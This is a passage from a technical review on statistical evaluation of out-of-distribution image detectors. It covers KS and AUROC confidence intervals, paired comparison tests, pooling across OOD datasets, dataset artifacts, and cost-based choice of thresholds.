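The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a much more cautious interval that also allows for the choice of threshold. It limits how far the ECDF of n independent scores, written F̂ here, is likely to be from the true distribution function F at any threshold:

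$$P\left(\max_t |\hat F(t) - F(t)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence overall, allow each group a 2.5% chance of exceeding its limit. With 1,000 inputs,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.025)}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.047$$

If both ECDFs are within 0.047 of the true CDFs at every threshold, J is within 0.094 of its true value at every threshold, and its maximum is within 0.094 of the true maximum. A sample D+ of 0.755 therefore has an interval from 0.661 to 0.849. Narrowing that to ±0.03 would take nearly 10,000 inputs in each group. The interval is wide because it holds for any pair of distributions and adds the largest error in one ECDF to the largest error in the other, as if both occurred at the same threshold.

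The bootstrap usually gives a narrower interval because it measures how much the peak varies for scores like these, rather than allowing for the worst possible case. We draw 1,000 ID scores with replacement from the original 1,000, resample the OOD scores the same way, and compute D+. After we repeat this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the D+ values form the interval. In the normal example, it would be roughly 0.06 wide.

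However, bootstrap values of D tend to be too high because D is a maximum. Resampling adds new noise to any accidental peaks already in the sample, and the maximum picks up both. For the worthless detector with 100 inputs in each group, the true D is 0, the sample D averages 0.12, and the resampled D averages about 0.17. The interval will almost never include 0, because D is 0 only when the two resampled ECDFs are identical. The problem is much smaller when J has one clear peak. Choosing the threshold on separate data avoids it, since the bootstrap then measures J at a fixed threshold.

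### Statistically significant but useless

The KS *test* uses D to judge whether so large a gap would be surprising if both groups came from the same distribution. In large samples, the test rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level when

$$D > 1.358\sqrt{\frac{n_{ID}+n_{OOD}}{n_{ID}\,n_{OOD}}}$$

With 10,000 inputs in each group, the critical value of D is 0.019, so a D of 0.02 is statistically significant. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, that D corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.51 and a detection accuracy of 51%. With only 100 inputs in each group, the critical value is 0.19, and even a D of 0.18 would not be significant.

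A test of the AUROC has the same limitation. If the true AUROC is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate with 10,000 inputs in each group is 0.004, so an estimate of 0.514 is about 3.5 standard errors above chance. With enough data, any test will detect a difference too small to be useful.

*ROC curve equivalence using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (Bradley, 2013) concludes that D is only evidence about whether the two distributions differ, not a meaningful measure of a classifier's performance. That seems too strong, because D+ determines the detection accuracy, which is a measure of performance. A p-value, however, depends on both the size of the gap between the distributions and the size of the test set, so it is a poor way to rank detectors.

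### Comparing AUROCs on the same inputs

Researchers usually run competing detectors on the same test images. An image that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other, so their errors rise and fall together and partly cancel in the difference. If r is the correlation between the two estimates,

$$SE(A_1 - A_2) = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1 SE_2}$$

Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.005. If the detectors ran on separate images, the correlation r between the two AUROC estimates would be 0, and their difference would have a standard error of 0.007. With r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.003. Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap doesn't account for this correlation, so it can miss a real difference.

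*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) obtains the correlation from a table that assumes normal distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed that assumption, and theirs is now the standard test. It works as follows:

1. For each OOD input, compute the share of ID inputs that it outscores, counting ties as half. For each ID input, compute the share of OOD inputs that outscore it. Do this for both detectors.
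2. Subtract one detector's shares from the other's, input by input. The average difference within either group is the difference in AUROC.
3. Divide the variance of the differences in each group by the number of inputs in that group. Add the two results and take the square root to get the standard error.
4. Divide the difference in AUROC by its standard error and look up the result in the normal distribution.

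Take the fifteen invented scores again, and a second detector that gives the same scores except that the OOD input at 0.30 gets 0.50. The AUROCs are 0.86 and 0.90. Among the five OOD inputs, one share rises by 0.2 and the others stay the same. Among the ten ID inputs, two shares rise by 0.1 and one by 0.2. The standard error of the difference is 0.046, so the improvement of 0.04 is less than one standard error and the p-value is 0.38. If we had wrongly treated the two tests as separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.129. (Fifteen inputs are too few to trust the normal approximation, but the arithmetic is the same for fifteen thousand.)

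The test can also be used to calculate how many inputs a comparison needs, and *powerROC* (2025) describes a web tool that does this. Suppose two detectors have AUROCs near 0.95 and normally distributed scores, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 at the 5% level. That takes about 1,500 inputs in each group if the correlation is 0.5, and about 3,000 if the detectors run on separate inputs. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) generalises the test to outcomes with more than two values, which might suit a test set whose images are graded by how unfamiliar they are.

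### Comparing KS statistics

*A test to compare KS statistics* (Hand and Krzanowski, 2011) points out that the ordinary KS test only tests whether a single ROC curve differs from the diagonal. It can't be used to test whether one detector has a higher KS statistic than another. The difference between two KS values varies by chance, by an amount that depends on the shape of the ROC curves and has no convenient formula.

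In *Testing the difference between two Kolmogorov–Smirnov values*, Krzanowski and Hand (2011) use simulation instead. They assume that some increasing transformation makes both groups' scores normal, possibly with different spreads, and estimate the shape of a common ROC curve from the two detectors. They then draw many pairs of samples from that curve and record the difference between each pair's KS values. If both detectors scored the same inputs, the simulated scores must be correlated too. The observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

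Hand and Krzanowski give the example of a scorecard for loan applicants. Its KS statistic was 0.378 on 500 good and 500 bad customers from the training data, and 0.304 on the same numbers of new customers. The drop of 0.074 exceeds the simulated 10% critical value of 0.064 but falls just short of the usual 5% value of 0.076. They still recommend reviewing the scorecard. Their slides recommend a paired test here, but the two samples contain different customers. Their software can also compare published KS values without the raw scores, by averaging over plausible curve shapes.

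The normality assumption is a weakness for OOD detection because some detectors recognise one part of the OOD data perfectly and the rest not at all. The paired bootstrap doesn't need this assumption. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), which compares ways of training a medical model, uses the same resampled test cases for every model and computes the difference between models for each resample. This preserves the correlation between the models' errors. For OOD detection, it makes sense to resample the ID and OOD inputs separately so that the group sizes stay fixed.

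Subtracting one D+ value from another cancels some of the upward bias, but not all of it. The bias is larger for a detector with a broad, flat peak, because more thresholds could produce the maximum by chance. It is safer to choose each detector's threshold on one half of the data and compare the J values on the other half. Then only the inputs on which the detectors disagree contribute to the difference. If there are 1,000 inputs in each group and two equally good detectors disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014.

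Two detectors can also have the same AUROC and D+ but different ROC curves. Bradley simulated two classifiers whose ROC curves are mirror images. Both have an AUROC of 0.78 and the same best error rate, and therefore the same D+, but one is better at low FPRs and the other at high TPRs. To compare them, he put both sets of scores on a common scale, then ran one KS test on the negative cases and another on the positive cases. With 140 cases in each class, the largest gap was 0.193, and he could reject the hypothesis that the curves were the same.

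His p-values are only rough, however. He treats the two tests as independent, but the common scale makes both classifiers flag the same total number of cases at every threshold. If one flags more negatives, it must flag that many fewer positives, so with equal group sizes the two tests measure the same gap. The standard critical values also assume separate samples, but here both classifiers score the same cases.

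### Variation between training runs

Everything so far treats the detector as fixed. If a research team trains the same network again with a different random seed or a different part of the training data, its scores will change, and a small p-value from DeLong's test says nothing about whether the winner would win again. Suppose the test-sample error is 0.005 and the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.010 between training runs. The average over five runs on the same test set then has a standard error of

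$$\sqrt{0.005^2 + \frac{0.010^2}{5}} \approx 0.0067$$

More training runs reduce only the second term. More test inputs reduce only the first.

The two kinds of error are easy to mix up. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) trained five versions of each model and reported their mean AUROC. DeLong's test accepts only one score per patient from each model, so the researchers averaged the five versions' scores for each patient before running it. The p-values therefore apply to the averaged scores and don't measure how much the five versions differ.

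Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, address training variation in OOD detection by adapting cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, or folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. They divide the ID images so that every fold contains all the ID categories in their original proportions, and they put all the images of each OOD category in a single fold. Some detectors train on examples of OOD images, and this division keeps the categories they are tested on out of their training data.

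When a dataset has nested categories, the way it is split into folds can cause errors. If "dog" is an ID category and the training folds happen to leave out one breed, the detector may flag that breed as OOD. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues therefore include every subcategory of the ID data in every fold. They also take OOD categories from the same broad groups as the ID categories, because telling dogs from birds would be too easy.

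To check the method, they compared eight detectors on eleven pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with and without OOD examples in training. They retrained a vision transformer for every split. As a reference, they averaged the results of 100 random splits, which they call the "benchmark truth". They then ran their cross-validation ten times and counted how often it found the same significant differences between detectors:

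| Measure (5% significance level) | Real differences found, out of 10 runs | False differences found, out of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 5% FPR | 9.84 | 2.00 |
| AUROC | 9.24 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy at a fixed threshold | 8.00 | 1.29 |

A "real" difference is one that was also significant in the benchmark truth. Across the five measures and two significance levels, cross-validation found real differences in 8.0 to 9.9 of the ten runs on average, and false ones in 0.5 to 2.1. The KS statistic was not one of the measures. Only the Mahalanobis detector's results differed significantly from its own benchmark truth, in one or two of the ten runs.

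This is decent evidence that a modest number of training runs can reproduce the conclusions of a hundred, but it is weaker than the hit rates suggest. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test for nearly all comparisons. It treats the detectors' results as independent samples, even though all the detectors ran on the same splits. A paired test would probably have found more differences, both in the cross-validation and in the benchmark truth. A test on few runs can also easily miss a difference, so finding no significant differences from the benchmark truth doesn't prove that the results match. Finally, the 100 reference splits come from the same image collections as the folds. Hand and Krzanowski warn that random splits of one dataset tend to overestimate future performance, so the benchmark truth may overestimate how well the detectors work on images from elsewhere.

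## Testing on several out-of-distribution datasets

A detector that works well on one OOD dataset can do badly on another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames OOD detection as a hypothesis test of a single ID distribution against a family of alternatives. Each OOD dataset represents only one member of that family, so researchers usually test on several.

Rankings change between datasets too. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) called OOD detection methods inconsistent across datasets, and Zhang and colleagues still found no overall winner among about 40 methods in 2024. Two of those methods show how large the reversals can be. KNN scores an image by the distance from its features to those of nearby training images, and ASH removes most of the network's activations before computing the logits. These are their average AUROCs:

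| | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

KNN wins easily when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, and ASH wins when ImageNet is.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD inputs resemble the ID data, and far-OOD inputs differ from it more obviously. For a skin-lesion classifier, a photograph of a scar would be near-OOD and a photograph of a car would be far-OOD.

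There is no agreed way to separate near-OOD from far-OOD datasets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues group them by content. They count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD because these also show specific objects, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. Similarity of content is hard to judge for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied categories, so they group its OOD datasets by how difficult detectors found them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet. This doesn't always hold when the datasets are grouped by content. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.803 on the near-OOD group and 0.778 on the far-OOD group.

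Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead compute four distances between each OOD dataset and the ID data, using the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A clustering algorithm then sorts the datasets into near, mid and far groups. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, images of house numbers fall in the mid group, although Zhang and colleagues call them far-OOD. With Tiny ImageNet as the ID data, they fall in the far group. A "far-OOD" result is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the datasets.

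### Averages that work and averages that mislead

Papers often average their results over the OOD datasets. The mean of the AUROCs on K datasets equals the AUROC on a pool in which every dataset has the same total weight. This is because the mean is the probability that an OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, when we choose the OOD image by picking one of the K datasets with equal chances and then a random image from it.

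The KS statistic doesn't work this way. The gap for the equally weighted pool is the average of the separate gaps at the *same* threshold, and D+ is the peak of that average:

$$D^+_{pool} = \max_t \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_t J_k(t)$$

The right-hand side is the mean of the separate D+ values, each taken at the best threshold for its dataset. The two sides are equal only if one threshold is best for all the datasets.

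Let the ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One OOD dataset has mean 1 and the other has mean 4, with the same standard deviation:

| | OOD mean 1 | OOD mean 4 | Mean of the two | Equally weighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.760 | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| D+ | 0.383 | 0.954 | 0.669 | 0.594 |
| Best threshold | 0.5 | 2.0 | – | 1.17 |

No single threshold achieves the mean D+ of 0.669. A user who doesn't know which kind of OOD input will arrive next can get at most 0.594.

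FPR95 also depends on which class is positive. If ID is positive, the threshold comes from the ID scores and is the same for every dataset, so the mean FPR95 equals the pooled FPR95 (0.375 in this example). If OOD is positive, each dataset has its own threshold. The mean is still 0.375, but a single threshold that catches 95% of the pooled OOD inputs also flags 61% of ID inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* sets its thresholds this way, separately for each type of anomaly. That is fine for comparing detectors on one type, but the average over types doesn't describe a system with one threshold.

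The weights given to the datasets affect every measure. Merging the image files gives larger datasets more weight. If the easy dataset in the example had nine times as many images as the hard one, the merged AUROC would be 0.974. In the ImageNet tests that Lee and Kang ran, one dataset, SSB-hard, supplied 55.6% of all OOD images. Averaging within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups and then taking the mean of the two gives yet another weighting. This changes some of their CIFAR-100 results by more than 0.01, because that benchmark has two near-OOD datasets and four far-OOD ones.

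### One threshold for every dataset

The same example shows what happens when a threshold chosen in one place is used in another:

| Threshold chosen on | t | ID inputs flagged | J, OOD mean 1 | J, OOD mean 4 | Average J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD mean 1 | 0.50 | 30.9% | 0.383 | 0.691 | 0.537 |
| OOD mean 4 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 0.136 | 0.954 | 0.545 |
| Both, equally weighted | 1.17 | 12.0% | 0.311 | 0.878 | 0.594 |
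| ID scores only | 1.64 | 5.0% | 0.209 | 0.941 | 0.575 |

A threshold tuned on the easy dataset misses 84% of the hard dataset. Tuning on the hard dataset instead causes so many false alarms that J on the easy dataset drops by more than a quarter. The threshold that uses no OOD data does better on average than either, though this depends on the distributions and on the choice of 5%.

As early as 2018, *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* combined five OOD test sets into one and described this as the closest match to real use, because a single threshold had to work for all five. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also want one fixed threshold for all datasets. Their comparison of ODIN and SNGP on CIFAR-10 shows the drawbacks such a threshold can have, using Tiny ImageNet, the house numbers and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as the OOD test sets.

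At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, J is 0.95 minus the share of OOD images missed. For ODIN it was 0.907 on Tiny ImageNet, 0.836 on LSUN and 0.44 on the house numbers, with an average of 0.73. (SNGP's J on Tiny ImageNet was 0.809.)

ODIN's AUROC of 0.899 on the house numbers means that D+ was at least 0.55, so the best separate threshold for them would have raised J by at least 0.11. That threshold must have been lower than the shared one, since raising the threshold could only have reduced the 49% of house numbers that ODIN caught. It would have flagged more than 5% of the ID images, with little benefit on Tiny ImageNet, where J was already 0.907.

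Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also chose a threshold on CIFAR-100, which was not one of the three test sets. This is a fair use of OOD data, but the choice of dataset matters. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for CIFAR-10, and a threshold that works for hard images may flag more ID images than necessary for easier OOD datasets, as the threshold of 0.5 did in the example.

More recent results are also uneven. Lee and Kang ran Mahalanobis++ on 11 ImageNet classifiers, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of the ID scores. On average, it missed 64.0% of near-OOD images and 34.4% of far-OOD images, so J was 0.31 for near-OOD and 0.61 for far-OOD.

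The same question arises in detecting AI-written text. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) chooses one threshold per detector by maximising balanced accuracy on validation data, then keeps it for texts from other sources and generators. This threshold is the KS threshold of the validation set. Fixing it in advance avoids the upward bias of choosing it on the test data.

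### When image processing gives the answer away

A high AUROC or D+ shows that the scores differ between two collections of images. The difference may have nothing to do with unfamiliar content.

The best-known flawed test sets come from the ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which cropped or shrank images from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images. Many later papers reused these images. *CSI* (2020) found that the shrunken images contained artificial noise from faulty image operations, and that a simple score could detect them surprisingly well. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reported that the distributed files of the cropped images had a black frame two pixels wide.

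*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) showed that a detector can score highly on some OOD datasets without any information about shapes or objects. Its baseline models only the colour values of individual pixels, using a mixture of three Gaussians. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it scored 99.03 out of 100 on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images and 99.77 on the shrunken LSUN images, but only 58.06 on the cropped LSUN images.

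*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the original LSUN images in several ways and ran the same detectors on each version to isolate the effect of resizing. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest, came closest to the popular test set and gave existing detectors unusually low FPRs.

OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out the shrunken versions of both datasets for this reason, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier still used shrunken and cropped LSUN images in 2026. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues didn't specify which versions they used, so some of ODIN's success on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN might come from how the images were processed.

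A quick check is to put some ID images through the same operations as the OOD images and score them again. If their scores rise towards the OOD scores, the detector is responding to the processing. Including an OOD dataset from the same source as the ID data also helps. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues test them against each other.

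### Learning to recognise the dataset

Even with clean images, a detector that learns from OOD examples might learn to recognise one dataset and still fail on other unfamiliar images. The usual safeguard is to train on half of an OOD dataset and test on the other half. This would catch a detector that had memorised individual images, but not one that had learned what the dataset as a whole looks like.

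Lee and Kang measured how much this matters by comparing two protocols. In the first, a detector learns from half of an OOD dataset and is tested on the other half. In the second, it is tested on the same images but learns only from the other OOD datasets. They call the difference in AUROC the inflation. For ImageNet, they used 11 classifiers and five OOD datasets. For CIFAR-100, they used six architectures, each trained three times, and six OOD datasets.

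As a reference, they built a score called VarRatio that needs no OOD data. It divides an image's distance from the nearest class centre by the variance of its distances from all the class centres, then takes the logarithm. They compared it with linear detectors fitted to either 13 summary measurements or all the classifier's features:

| | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
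|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio (nothing fitted) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| All features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, fitting all the features seems to raise the AUROC by 0.098, but the gain is only 0.025 on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.137 becomes a loss of 0.061 on a new dataset.

The effect is larger at a fixed threshold. With 5% of ID images flagged, the detector that uses all the features has a J of 0.90 on ImageNet when it has learned from the same dataset and 0.60 when it hasn't, compared with 0.53 for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, its J falls from 0.69 to 0.15, below VarRatio's 0.22. Switching from the AUROC to the KS statistic doesn't protect against this effect, because the raw scores would also give a high D+ under the first protocol.

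Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this. When Lee and Kang gave networks the same 13 measurements and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the AUROC on new ImageNet datasets fell only from 0.902 to 0.898. The information available to the detector mattered more, and two controls also point to this cause.

In the first control, a detector received an image's distances from all the class centres, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 and 0.068. The inflation was larger with the fixed order for all 17 classifiers. The second control compared the 13 summary measurements, which also hide the classes, with 13 random combinations of the classifier's features, which don't. On ImageNet,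 the inflation was 0.019 for the measurements and 0.109 for the random combinations.

So the detectors seem to learn which ID classes a particular OOD dataset resembles. This helps them detect other images from that dataset but is of little use on a dataset that resembles different classes.

For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation. Let Δ be the displacement from the average ID image to the average image of the OOD dataset being tested, in the space of features that the detector uses, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. On the scale of d, the distance between two normal distributions, the inflation is

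$$d_{same} - d_{new} = \lVert \Delta \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

If all OOD datasets lay in the same direction from the ID data, θ would be 0 and the detector would perform no worse on a new OOD dataset. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation on ImageNet.

Learning from more OOD datasets reduces the inflation. With the classes visible on ImageNet, it fell from 0.137 when the detector learned from one other dataset to 0.083 with four, and it was still falling. Tuning one constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset caused practically no inflation, which suggests that this common practice is safe. The evidence covers only two image benchmarks, linear detectors and one type of network.

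### Grading the shift

A detector meant to respond to new content should perform better as the content becomes less familiar and about the same as the style changes. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They consider a yes-or-no OOD label too crude, since some benchmarks count an "African bush elephant" as OOD when "African elephant" is an ID category.

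They split CLIP's features into a content part and a style part, using text descriptions that changed only the content or only the style. They then measured how far 11.6 million images were from ImageNet's ID images in each part, and used those distances to sort the images into eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift. They tested eight detectors on the resulting groups.

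The AUROC of six of the eight detectors rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, while the results of GradNorm and RankFeat changed little with content. The choice of images in a benchmark can therefore make the same detector look excellent or poor. Larger covariate shifts slightly lowered the AUROC of most detectors, perhaps because an unusual style makes the content harder to recognise.

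Photographs offer only a limited range of styles, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass. With these more extreme styles, several detectors flagged images more readily as the style moved further from ImageNet's. The Mahalanobis detector gained 2.9 points of AUROC per level of covariate shift and 2.7 per level of semantic shift, so it responded to style at least as strongly as to content. At low levels of semantic shift, most detectors did better on generated images than on photographs. Long and colleagues suspect that detectors pick up patterns specific to generated images.

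Their levels depend on how CLIP measures similarity, and they acknowledge that the split between content and style is imperfect. Content and style also tend to change together in real collections. None of the photographs with the smallest semantic shift had the largest covariate shift.

### A procedure for several datasets

1. **Choose the datasets.** Include near-OOD and far-OOD data, name every dataset and version, and check that ID and OOD images went through the same processing. If the detector learns from OOD examples, test it on datasets that it has never seen.
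2. **Fix the threshold before the test.** Use ID scores alone, or a separate OOD validation set. Zhang and colleagues make sure that the categories in their validation set don't appear in the OOD test sets.
3. **Report each dataset separately.** Give the AUROC, and the TPR and J at the fixed threshold. The FPR is the same for every dataset because the ID inputs and the threshold don't change.
4. **Pool the datasets with equal weight.** Average their ECDFs at each threshold, subtract the result from F_ID, and report the peak as the pooled D+, along with its threshold. Put J at the fixed threshold next to it.

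In the example with two normal OOD datasets, the pooled D+ is 0.594. Choosing the threshold from ID scores alone gives a pooled J of 0.575, which is only 0.019 lower. However, at that threshold the detector catches 99% of one dataset and 26% of the other, a difference that can't be seen in the pooled figures.

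## Choosing the measure for the decision at hand

In a skin clinic, a missed OOD photograph might lead to a needless biopsy, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. Neither the AUROC nor the KS statistic accounts for how harmful each type of error is or how often OOD inputs arrive, so we need to work out when each measure leads to a good decision.

### The expected cost of a threshold

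Let q be the share of incoming inputs that are OOD, c_miss the cost of a missed OOD input, and c_false the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per input at threshold t is

$$C(t) = q\,c_{miss}\,[1-\text{TPR}(t)] + (1-q)\,c_{false}\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising

$$\text{TPR}(t) - k\,\text{FPR}(t) \qquad\text{where}\qquad k = \frac{(1-q)\,c_{false}}{q\,c_{miss}}$$

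If the losses from the two kinds of error are equal after we multiply each by how often its kind of input occurs, then k is 1 and the quantity to maximise is J(t). The KS threshold therefore gives the lowest expected loss.

Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms. For other values of k, this trade-off is worthwhile until the ROC curve's slope falls to k. On a smooth, concave curve that bends at every point, the slope is 1 only at the KS threshold, so that threshold is best only when k is 1. On a stepped curve, it can be best for a range of k. For the fifteen invented scores, the KS threshold of 0.45 is best for any k from 2/3 to 2.

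If 1% of inputs are OOD, k is 1 only when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If half are OOD, k is 1 only when the two errors are equally bad. Baranovski lists this dependence on the OOD frequency as a limitation of J.

Using the KS threshold when it doesn't suit the decision can be worse than using no detector. At its KS threshold, the detector with normally distributed scores, equal spread and an AUROC of 0.95 has a TPR of 0.878 and an FPR of 0.122. Among 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, it misses about 12 and raises about 1,210 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to about 1,330 false alarms. With the detector off, all 100 OOD inputs would be missed, which is equivalent to 1,000 false alarms. A higher threshold, with a TPR of 0.57 and an FPR of 0.016, reduces the total to about 590.

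If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the KS threshold is too high. Its errors are equivalent to about 13,450 false alarms, compared with 9,900 for flagging every input and 5,840 at the best threshold. The detector's D+ is about 0.755 in all three cases.

The same arithmetic works for published results. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) uses handwritten digits as ID data and pictures of clothing as OOD data. One of its detectors uses the maximum softmax probability. Another uses the Wasserstein distance between the classifier's output and a uniform distribution. This distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

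| | Maximum softmax probability | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.799 | 0.853 |
| TPR | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| FPR | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Misses per 10,000 inputs, if 1% are OOD | 36 | 24 |
| False alarms per 10,000 inputs | 396 | 515 |

The Wasserstein detector has a higher AUROC and a higher J (0.706 against 0.599). But at these thresholds it has 12 fewer misses and 119 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Other thresholds might change the comparison.

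### Precision when OOD inputs are rare

Costs are often hard to put into numbers. An easier question is how many of the flagged inputs will turn out to be OOD. This share is the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,\text{TPR}}{q\,\text{TPR} + (1-q)\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.878}{0.01 \times 0.878 + 0.99 \times 0.122} \approx 0.07$$

At the KS threshold, only about 7% of flagged inputs are OOD. A doctor would look at around fourteen ordinary flagged photographs for each OOD one and might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

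On a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the same threshold has a precision of 88%. Precision and the area under the precision-recall curve both depend on the benchmark's mix of ID and OOD inputs. Readers can calculate the precision in use from the test's TPR and FPR and their own q.

Every threshold is the cheapest one for some ratio of costs, whether or not anyone had that ratio in mind. These are the figures for the same normal detector when 1% of inputs are OOD:

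| Threshold set by | TPR | FPR | Precision | Cheapest if a miss costs this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 34% | 7 |
| FPR of 5% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 13% | 32 |
| Largest J (KS) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7% | 99 |
| TPR of 95% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 4% | 304 |

Choosing a threshold requires the TPR as well as precision, because precision is often highest when the detector flags only a few obvious cases and misses the rest.

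Calculating precision also requires an estimate of q, the share of inputs that are OOD. If someone inspects 1,000 random inputs and finds ten OOD, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 1.6%. Precision at the KS threshold would then be between 3% and 10%.

### One threshold or all of them

Adeodato and Melo call the maximum KS distance a "poor single point metric". They argue that a classifier's threshold can't be known until someone has decided how to use the classifier, so an evaluation before then should cover the whole range of scores. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) adds that the KS statistic is an expected cost only under "unrealistic convenience assumptions".

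That seems too harsh as a general rule. The assumption behind the KS threshold is that k equals 1, which could be roughly right in a skin clinic, where a needless biopsy might well cost as much as 99 quick looks at a photograph. The statistic also has a plain meaning. A D+ of 0.755 comes with a threshold at which the detector catches 88% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 12% of ID inputs. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't give a user a threshold or the error rates to expect.

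Adeodato and Melo object to using only the peak of the KS curve. They recommend plotting the whole curve because its horizontal axis shows the share of inputs flagged, which an ROC curve doesn't show. A manager who has time to review 10% of inputs can find that point and see how well the classifier separates the groups there. For OOD detection, the axis has to be redrawn for the expected q. At a threshold of 0.45, the example detector flags 40% of the fifteen inputs, but it would flag about 21% of a stream with 1% OOD inputs.

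### The dispute over AUROC and costs

The AUROC also has a problem with how it weights the two kinds of error. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, grants that it is objective, since it requires no choices from the user, but argues that it has a serious deficiency. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call it "fundamentally incoherent" because it weights the severity of the two errors differently for different classifiers.

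To see why, scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If the probability of being OOD rises with the score, the cheapest threshold is the score at which that probability equals c. Each threshold therefore corresponds to one value of c. Since the AUROC weights thresholds by how many inputs score near them, it also weights each value of c by how many inputs have an OOD probability near c. Averaging the lowest achievable cost with those weights gives

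$$\text{average lowest cost} = 2q(1-q)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

The weights depend on the detector's own scores, even though the clinic's error costs stay the same whichever detector it buys. For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed and ID and OOD inputs are equally common. Values of c between 0.4 and 0.6, where the two errors cost nearly the same, then get 28% of the weight for a detector with d = 1 (AUROC 0.760) but 10% for one with d = 2 (AUROC 0.921).

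Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the distribution of c in advance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the detector's lowest achievable loss, averaged over that distribution, to the same average for a useless detector, so it is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

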